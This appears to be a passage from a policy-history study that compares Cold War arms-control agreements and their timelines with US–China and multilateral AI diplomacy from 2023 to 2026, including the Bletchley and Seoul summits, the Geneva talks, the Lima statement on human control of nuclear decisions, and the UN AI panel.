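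The Incidents at Sea Agreement arose separately, after American and Soviet ships had been colliding and their aircraft had been flying dangerously close to each other. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, 32 months later. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to naval staffs who worked on practical questions away from public attention. The agreement, signed on 25 May 1972, obliged both navies to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations, refrain from simulated attacks and meet every year to review incidents. According to FAS, the American navy secretary judged in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

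Some simple measures came much later. The U.S. Department of State's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that the two governments agreed only in 1987 to set up risk reduction centres, which began work in April 1988 and carried, among other messages, the launch notices required since 1971 and 1972.

### Whether small measures came first

There is little sign that the hotline brought the missile limits closer, although it came before them, as it should have if confidence-building measures lead to limits. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used the hotline to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. At Glassboro later that month, Kosygin still would not move ahead on missile limits. The leaders could communicate well enough, and the obstacles to limits were not problems of communication.

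The small measures of 1971 and 1972 came alongside the limits on missiles. Both September 1971 agreements came out of the missile talks, and the governments signed them 133 days after announcing what SALT would limit. The naval agreement came one day before the SALT accords, and Moscow had agreed to discuss it only after a year of missile talks. The U.S. Naval Institute sees Nixon's early push to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign to Moscow that he was serious about arms control. In that case, a limit on weapons helped prepare the way for a small measure.

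A supporter of small steps could plausibly answer that the accident talks gave the SALT delegations something to agree on while the main issue was stuck, though the leaders themselves broke the deadlock.

The links between declarations and treaties are easier to trace. Johnson's non-proliferation proposal of January 1964 drew on the Irish resolution, and American officials pressed for the Outer Space Treaty to give more substance to the 1963 resolution. The test ban also seems to have helped agreement on space, since the Soviet position softened after it. With so few cases, though, improving relations could still account for both the earlier and the later agreements.

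### Intervals from 1945 to 1972

The table lists two proposals that failed in this period, then the agreements in order of signature. Each interval starts from a proposal that led to the agreement, though in several rows another starting date would be defensible. SALT, for example, took more than eight years if counted from the freeze proposal of 1964. The intervals for the two agreements of September 1971 are upper limits because they are counted from the opening of SALT, the earliest possible start.

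Only the hotline and the test ban clearly went from proposal to signature in less than a year. Small measures were not always quick. The naval agreement took over four years, longer than the Antarctic Treaty or the test ban.

| Step | First proposal | Signed | Days to signature | In force or working | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 14 June 1946 | Never | – | – | – |
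| Open Skies | July 1955 | Not until 1992 | – | – | – |
| IAEA Statute | 8 December 1953 | 26 October 1956 | 1,053 | 29 July 1957 | 276 |
| Testing moratorium | 22 August 1958 | No signed text | – | 31 October 1958 | – |
| Antarctic Treaty | 2 May 1958 | 1 December 1959 | 578 | 23 June 1961 | 570 |
| Hotline | 12 December 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 190 | 30 August 1963 | 71 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 27 August 1962 | 5 August 1963 | 343 | 10 October 1963 | 66 |
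| Outer Space Treaty | 22 September 1960 | 27 January 1967 | 2,318 | 10 October 1967 | 256 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 17 October 1958 | 1 July 1968 | 3,545 | 5 March 1970 | 612 |
| Accident measures | After 17 November 1969 | 30 September 1971 | At most 682 | 30 September 1971 | 0 |
| Hotline satellite upgrade | After 17 November 1969 | 30 September 1971 | At most 682 | January 1978 | About 2,300 |
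| Incidents at Sea Agreement | March 1968 | 25 May 1972 | About 1,530 | 25 May 1972 | 0 |
| SALT I (ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement) | 21 January 1967 | 26 May 1972 | 1,952 | 3 October 1972 | 130 |

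## The first AI summit and the promise of US–China talks, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, half a century after the first limits on missiles. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. An official expert group had been meeting on them since 2016 and produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019. But by 2023 its members still disagreed on how to define such weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. That year governments began holding summits on military AI as a whole and on the most capable commercial models.

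### The Hague and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that the Dutch government announced the summit at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and then consulted other states region by region. The summit was therefore probably not a response to ChatGPT. Representatives of 80 states met in private on the second day. Fifty-seven governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint call to action. India and Brazil attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

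The call committed its signatories to very little. They said in its 25 points (REAIM, 2023) that they would work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using military AI. Most of the other points acknowledge a risk or invite states, companies and researchers to share what they know. The signatories also recognised that a military could fall behind by adopting AI too slowly or cause inadvertent harm by adopting it before testing it properly.

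At the same summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was more specific than the call, with twelve guidelines on matters such as legal reviews and oversight by senior officials, but at first no other government publicly signed it. American diplomats spent the next eight months negotiating the wording. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that just over thirty states had endorsed a revised version. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported that the number had reached 45, without China, by the formal relaunch on 13 November.

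Endorsing states said they would carry out ten measures, including training the people who use military AI, testing systems throughout their life, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promised to publish "appropriate information" about their progress, but nobody checks it. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) stresses that the declaration adds no obligations under international law. Steene had helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon.

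The United States gained these endorsements partly by dropping the February version's clause calling on states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many prospective signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. He suggested that Washington take the clause to the other permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. That was sensible, since the promise means most when nuclear-armed states make it.

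Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons disliked the approach, and an official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the February text an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. By contrast, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the November version as a possible path to binding rules in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. The endorsing states agreed to keep refining the measures but did not promise to negotiate a treaty.

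### Proposals from the UN, China and the G7

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council, chaired by Britain, held its first formal meeting on AI but took no decision. China's representative said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the American representative warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to the Inquirer's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

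In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN secretary-general António Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the IAEA as one possible model. He pointed out that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because powerful models were already widely available, people could move them around the world with hardly a trace, and private companies led their development. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year. He also urged states to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons, and to conclude a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

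On 18 October President Xi Jinping announced China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* at a forum in Beijing, and five days later China sent the text to the UN. The initiative, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for AI that "always remains under human control" and supported discussions at the UN on a new international institution. It also said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back. The last phrase probably referred to American export controls, which Xi criticised directly when he met Biden a month later.

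The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China, had started its own talks, the Hiroshima AI Process, at a summit in May. On 30 October its leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct. They called on the organisations that develop advanced AI to commit to the code (G7, 2023), so they were mostly asking companies, rather than governments, to act.

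Washington and Beijing each had a set of principles that the other had not endorsed. Both wanted safe AI under human control, but they disagreed about who should write the rules and whether one country could deny another the technology.

### The Bletchley summit

Britain published its objectives for an AI safety summit on 4 September 2023. Fifty-eight days later, on 1 November, about 150 ministers, officials, company leaders and academics met at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre. Guests over the two days included Harris, Guterres, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology.

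The decision to invite China was controversial in Britain. The South China Morning Post reported that the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. But China was second only to the United States in AI investment and development, so a statement about the most advanced models would have been obviously incomplete without China.

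On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models' strongest capabilities (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the danger could come from deliberate misuse or from models that do not do what humans intend. The declaration does not mention military AI.

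The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration were much weaker than its warning. Governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to understand the risks and "as appropriate act" on them, and to support a network of scientific research. Each remained free to set its own policy. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but required nothing of them. The declaration set no deadlines and expressed only a hope of meeting again in 2024.

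A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the declaration as a jumble of platitudes. It said agreement between so many governments was nothing new, because all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a text on AI ethics in 2021. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) praised Britain for bringing China to the table and called the results powerful. The criticism is fair in that the declaration created no binding obligations. But the United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, which weakens the comparison. At Bletchley, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both accepted in writing that the most advanced models could cause a catastrophe, and officials on each side could then quote that statement to the other.

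China did not join the most practical agreement of the summit. On 2 November ten countries and the European Union met with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes tests for risks, including those to national security, and cooperation between governments "with aligned interests". That wording may help explain why China did not join, though neither government gave a reason. Wu's ministry said he attended a senior meeting that day, but Britain had not listed him as a participant and he was not in the group photograph, according to the Reuters report *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023).

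Government testing came closer to verification than anything else states agreed on AI that year. But the plan set no limits to test against, and companies took part voluntarily.

Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Participants also suggested that, in some circumstances, developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. If states had agreed to impose such a requirement on each other, it would have been arms control in the narrow sense. The participants left these ideas for later summits, which South Korea and France had offered to host.

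Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models, and planned to work with similar institutes elsewhere, including one in the United States. All the countries present supported an international scientific report on frontier AI, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from those countries. The report gave China a continuing part in the work begun at Bletchley, although China stayed out of the testing plan.

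### Biden and Xi at Woodside

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Declaration, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Biden credited the meeting's overall progress to months of earlier diplomacy between the two governments. Bletchley may have made the agreement on AI talks easier to reach, but the short gap does not show that one led to the other.

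The leaders issued no joint statement. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, and the two differed on the purpose of the AI talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) says they agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, including talks on AI. It does not mention AI risk and presents AI as a field of common interest, alongside climate change and trade.

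The readouts also show why cooperation would be difficult. The White House wrote that the United States would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology to undermine US security. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden that export controls and investment screening "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". American officials could leave export controls out of talks about risk, but Chinese officials had good reason to raise them if the talks were about cooperation.

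Neither readout gave a date, place or agenda for the talks, or the rank of the delegates. That evening, Biden told reporters only that the two sides would "get our experts together" on risk and safety, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). By comparison, the two leaders agreed to set up a working group on illegal drugs.

### Steps reached by the end of 2023

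The table scores the year's events on the six-step scale. Days count from ChatGPT's release.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Days | US and China both took part | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action | 16 February | 78 | Yes | 1 and 2, among many states |
| US declaration on military AI, first version | 16 February | 78 | No, US alone | None |
| Security Council meeting | 18 July | 230 | Yes | 1, among many states |
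| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October | 322 | No, China alone | None |
| G7 principles and code | 30 October | 334 | No, US only | 2, among allies |
| US declaration on military AI, with endorsers | 1 November | 336 | No, US only | 2, among many states |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 336 | Yes | 1 and 2, among many states |
| Bletchley testing plan | 2 November | 337 | No, US only | 2, among eleven participants |
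| Woodside agreement to hold talks | 15 November | 350 | Yes | None yet |

The Hague call is the earliest joint declaration in the table, but Bletchley is a better measure of how fast governments reacted to ChatGPT, because the Dutch had planned their summit before ChatGPT's release. Bletchley came 336 days after the release. The Moscow communiqué of December 1945 came sooner, 164 days after the first atomic test.

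Woodside scores nothing because the United States and China had only promised talks on AI, not yet held them. They held those talks about six months later. Washington and Moscow took 504 days to begin the missile talks they announced in July 1968.

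## The Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear decisions, 2024

The talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, 181 days after the two presidents met and 195 days after the Bletchley Declaration. On 16 November, 186 days after the talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China had now taken the first two steps on the scale, official talks and a joint declaration, without other governments, and each step had taken about six months.

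### Seven hours in Geneva

About nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior White House official for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The other Chinese participants came from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to the White House (2024).

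Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that the foreign ministry's arms control department usually handles international negotiations on AI. It concluded from the choice of Yang that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, with AI safety as a secondary concern.

The two governments had also announced different agendas. A senior American official told reporters the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim for "deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The official ruled out joint research and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", as quoted in CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. China's foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other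 issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item left room for a complaint about export controls.

Both governments published readouts the next day. The White House wrote that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gave no examples. Geopolitechs took this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese foreign ministry, in a readout translated by Geopolitechs, reported its own "stern stance" on American restrictions and called for the UN to lead the governance of AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. According to the Chinese readout,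 the two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, but they had already accepted that at Bletchley.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the lack of progress to the makeup of the delegations. He writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The delegation lists only partly support this, since Beijing also sent officials from its science and industry ministries. But the agendas and readouts fit Singer's broader point that the two sides expected different conversations.

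Experts outside government were divided in much the same way. Geopolitechs reported that at meetings in the months before Geneva, American specialists mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI models helping people make biological weapons. Most Chinese specialists were more concerned about export controls and their country's right to develop AI. Some also argued that China was already ahead on regulation. Chinese companies had to meet legal requirements on training data and safety evaluation, while Congress had passed no comparable law and the White House relied on voluntary commitments.

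### Why no second round followed

That summer both governments still said they wanted to meet again. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in late August and told reporters he had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to a White House transcript (2024). In the Chinese account, published in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, the two sides agreed to hold a video call between military commanders and a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The commanders spoke about two weeks later. The AI delegations did not meet again before Biden left office, 251 days after the Geneva talks.

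Neither government had much reason to hurry. Washington would not negotiate on export controls, the subject that mattered most to Beijing. Singer writes that it rejected any exchange of "chips for safety", in which it would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The American election in November probably reduced the incentive further, because Chinese officials could not know whether the next president would want the talks. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend them. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

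### Agreements among many states

Washington and Beijing cooperated more easily at the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and on 1 July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's resolution (White House, 2024). But both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI, so neither government had to change its policy on chips or weapons to support them.

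The second global AI summit opened in Seoul on 21 May, a week after the Geneva talks and 202 days after the Bletchley summit opened. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusiveness goals alongside safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would become severe. China joined neither agreement, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

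Companies promised more at Seoul than governments did. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. No government had accepted such a condition on its own AI programmes. However, the companies could set their own thresholds, and no outside body could enforce them.

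The year's only treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature on 5 September 2024, about two years after negotiations began. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. To enter into force, the convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council, followed by a wait of about three months.

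The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights throughout their use, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. It does not apply to national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. For private companies, parties can either apply the convention's rules directly or take other measures to the same end. The convention is binding, but it is not arms control because it does not limit what anyone may build. China did not take part in the negotiations.

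On 9 and 10 September, Seoul also hosted the second summit on military AI. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse the blueprint, although it had supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague, nineteen months earlier.

| Date in 2024 | Text | United States | China | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
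| 21 March | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Proposed | Co-sponsored | Non-binding |
| 21 May | Seoul Declaration | Joined | Did not join | Non-binding |
| 22 May | Seoul ministerial statement | Joined | Did not join | Non-binding |
| 1 July | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Co-sponsored | Proposed | Non-binding |
| 5 September | Council of Europe convention | Signed | Did not sign | Binding once in force |
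| 10 September | Blueprint on military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Non-binding |

China joined none of the non-UN texts in the table, which was consistent with its position in Geneva that the UN should be the main forum. As a result, by the autumn of 2024 the summits had lost much of what had made Bletchley unusual, which was that both leading AI powers backed the same text.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

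Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. They signed no document. The White House wrote in its readout that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons. The matching accounts make that point a political declaration by both governments, even without a joint text.

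The United States had already made a broader promise in 2022, when it committed with Britain and France to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy that year contained a similar pledge. In June 2023 Sullivan said Washington would seek a global accord to stop AI from authorising a nuclear strike without a human in the loop, as the Deccan Herald reported. At the time, the American declaration on military AI still contained similar wording.

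American officials had hoped to get a bilateral pledge at Woodside. Newspapers reported beforehand that one was coming, but the presidents did not even set up formal discussions on it, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment, according to VOA's coverage of the talks. The senior official who briefed reporters on Geneva would not say whether such a pledge was likely.

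Lonergan notes that China had already warned, in a 2021 position paper, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage the global strategic balance. But China avoided a specific commitment on nuclear weapons. Lawfare suggested that the American pledge of 2022 might have made an agreement less attractive to China, because the United States would be conceding nothing new. Chinese officials may also have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, adds that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing China would openly depart from Russia's position.

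In July 2024 China suspended separate arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI. In Lima, a reporter who described the blueprint as ruling out AI in nuclear launches asked what had changed in the 67 days since. Sullivan told the reporter to ask Beijing, according to the White House transcript (2024). China may have preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington rather than in a document that other governments had drafted, but no Chinese official has confirmed this.

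The pledge in the Lima statement probably owed more to narrower and more senior talks than to the Geneva talks, although AI Safety in China treats the statement as a result of Geneva. Sullivan writes that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate, so the work must have begun at least six months before Geneva. He and Wang already had their own channel for it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also mentions a 2024 working group on nuclear command and control. Geneva may still have helped, since the officials there discussed the danger that a computer could trigger a nuclear war.

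The statement took 367 days from the Woodside summit, nearly twice as long as the hotline took from proposal to signature. It took a little over six months from the State Department's public request in May. The longer figure is the better measure because American officials were already seeking the pledge at Woodside.

### Early warning, advice and verification

The statement Biden and Xi made in Lima is narrower than the Western pledge of 2022. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the United States, Britain and France promised human involvement in actions critical to both "informing" and carrying out such a decision. Much of the risk from AI arises before that decision, when military systems collect and interpret the information on which a leader will act.

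For example, an AI system that analyses satellite and radar data could wrongly report an incoming attack. A president who then ordered a nuclear strike would have made the decision personally, as the Lima statement requires, but on the basis of a machine's error. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, and a leader with a few minutes to respond would have little chance to check the warning.

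Similar problems affect decision-support software, which summarises a crisis and suggests responses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may choose from a list of algorithm-generated options and so miss more creative ones that people would have thought of. The article also considers how an autonomous weapon with conventional explosives could provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking a site connected to the other side's nuclear forces. The first attack would not have involved a decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement would not cover it.

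The two governments did not define "human control". The term could cover both an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in seconds and a leader who spends an hour questioning advisers. The Arms Control Association argues that the principle, though necessary, is insufficient for this reason. Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or rules, or held sustained discussions about how each would put the principle into practice.

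A complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems would avoid some of these questions, but Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a ban unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. He proposes that the United States and China agree on more detailed "red lines" and methods of assessing risk, and try to bring in Russia, Britain and France.

Compliance would be hard to verify even if the text were more precise. Sullivan points out that each side can detect the physical signatures of the other's missiles and warheads, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything one of them can do. The software would also be inside some of the most secret systems either country owns. Satellites made the 1972 missile limits verifiable, but they cannot show whether a person or a program assessed a radar signal.

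### A first commitment or a restatement

Sullivan defended the Lima statement as a beginning, telling reporters that the two governments had never made such a statement together and that "you need to start somewhere". He thought the danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not think either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He later wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", so even agreeing on an obvious principle took real effort.

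Sceptics can accept all of that and still think the statement had little practical effect. The United States had bound itself to a stronger version of the commitment two years earlier, and in October 2024 Biden had prohibited the use of AI to bypass existing nuclear launch procedures, as Nover reported. Sullivan conceded that hardly any reasonable person would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that China intended to do so. On this view, the two leaders promised not to do something that neither had planned, with no way to check each other's compliance.

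The sceptics are right about the immediate effect, but a promise of this kind can still be useful later. The 1963 UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit also ruled out something Washington had not planned, and it prepared the way for the Outer Space Treaty. But the United States expected it could check that promise with its own tracking systems, and neither side has a comparable way to check the Lima commitment.

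People who have negotiated with China also tend to see nuclear risk as one of the more promising subjects. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for US–China talks on AI. They gave only two, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive talks. The group was small and came from Kimmel's own contacts, so the result is suggestive at best. The earlier success in Lima may also have influenced the answers.

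Further work depended on Biden's successor. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would act on the statement, and the two governments did not reach their next understanding on military decisions until November 2026.

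## AI diplomacy from January 2025 to August 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. Over the next nineteen months, governments held two more global AI summits, a third summit on military AI and the first session of a new UN forum. The United States and China made much less progress with each other. After their Geneva talks, neither government publicly described any meeting between them as a round of AI talks until delegations met in New York 28 months later, in September 2026.

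### The Paris and New Delhi summits

France hosted the third global AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. It named the meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its meeting at Bletchley an AI Safety Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that France used the event to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* reports that AI's risks became a marginal topic.

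Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China and India, signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement covers only civil uses of AI. It lists safety as one of seven qualities AI should have, along with openness, inclusiveness and transparency.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, DW reported. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". The refusals drew strong criticism, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, although the declaration was not legally binding.

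The change of administration explains the American refusal better than it explains the new agenda. France had its own reasons to promote investment, and under Biden the Seoul Declaration had already put innovation and inclusiveness alongside safety.

India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the summit's focus shifted decisively from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration, which observers had expected on Friday, appeared late on Saturday with the support of both the United States and China. At that point 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, later put the total at 91.

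The New Delhi Declaration was the first main text from a global AI summit that both leading AI powers supported since Bletchley, 843 days earlier. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. At Bletchley the two governments had accepted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas the New Delhi text presents secure and robust AI mainly as a basis for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits". The American endorsement is weak evidence of a new interest in global rules, because nine days earlier the United States had voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI.

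### The military summit in Spain

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a commitment to 20 principles on the second day, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China both declined, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Forty states had endorsed the document by late February, when RSIS (2026) found that, unlike the earlier texts from The Hague and Seoul, it had neither power's support. *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 states, including three with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan). That was still fewer than at either earlier summit.

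The refusal was a bigger change for Washington than for Beijing. China had already declined the Seoul blueprint, but the United States had endorsed both earlier texts and written its own declaration in 2023. Several delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made other governments hesitate to sign too. Dawn reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Both explanations are plausible, but the second applied equally in 2023, when the United States and China did sign. RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit.

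The table compares the two series. Intervals run from one opening day to the next, and the last two columns show whether each government backed the main text.

| Summit | Opened | Days since previous summit in series | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global AI summits** | | | | |
| Bletchley | 1 November 2023 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | 202 | Yes | No |
| Paris | 10 February 2025 | 265 | No | Yes |
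| New Delhi | 16 February 2026 | 371 | Yes | Yes |
| **Military AI summits** | | | | |
| The Hague | 15 February 2023 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul | 9 September 2024 | 572 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña | 4 February 2026 | 513 | No | No |

The global summits became less frequent each time.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which it decided to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance but left the details for later. In November the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead negotiations on those details, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The negotiations led to *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution the General Assembly adopted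 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | – |
| Resolution creating both bodies | 26 August 2025 | 338 |
| Appointment of the panel | 12 February 2026 | 170 |
| Opening of the first Dialogue | 6 July 2026 | 144 |

The process took 652 days. Negotiations over what the two bodies could do took more than half of that time and left them with few powers. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its two chairs. Neither body can set rules, inspect a laboratory or demand information from a government or company, and neither may deal with military AI.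 The Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in 2027.

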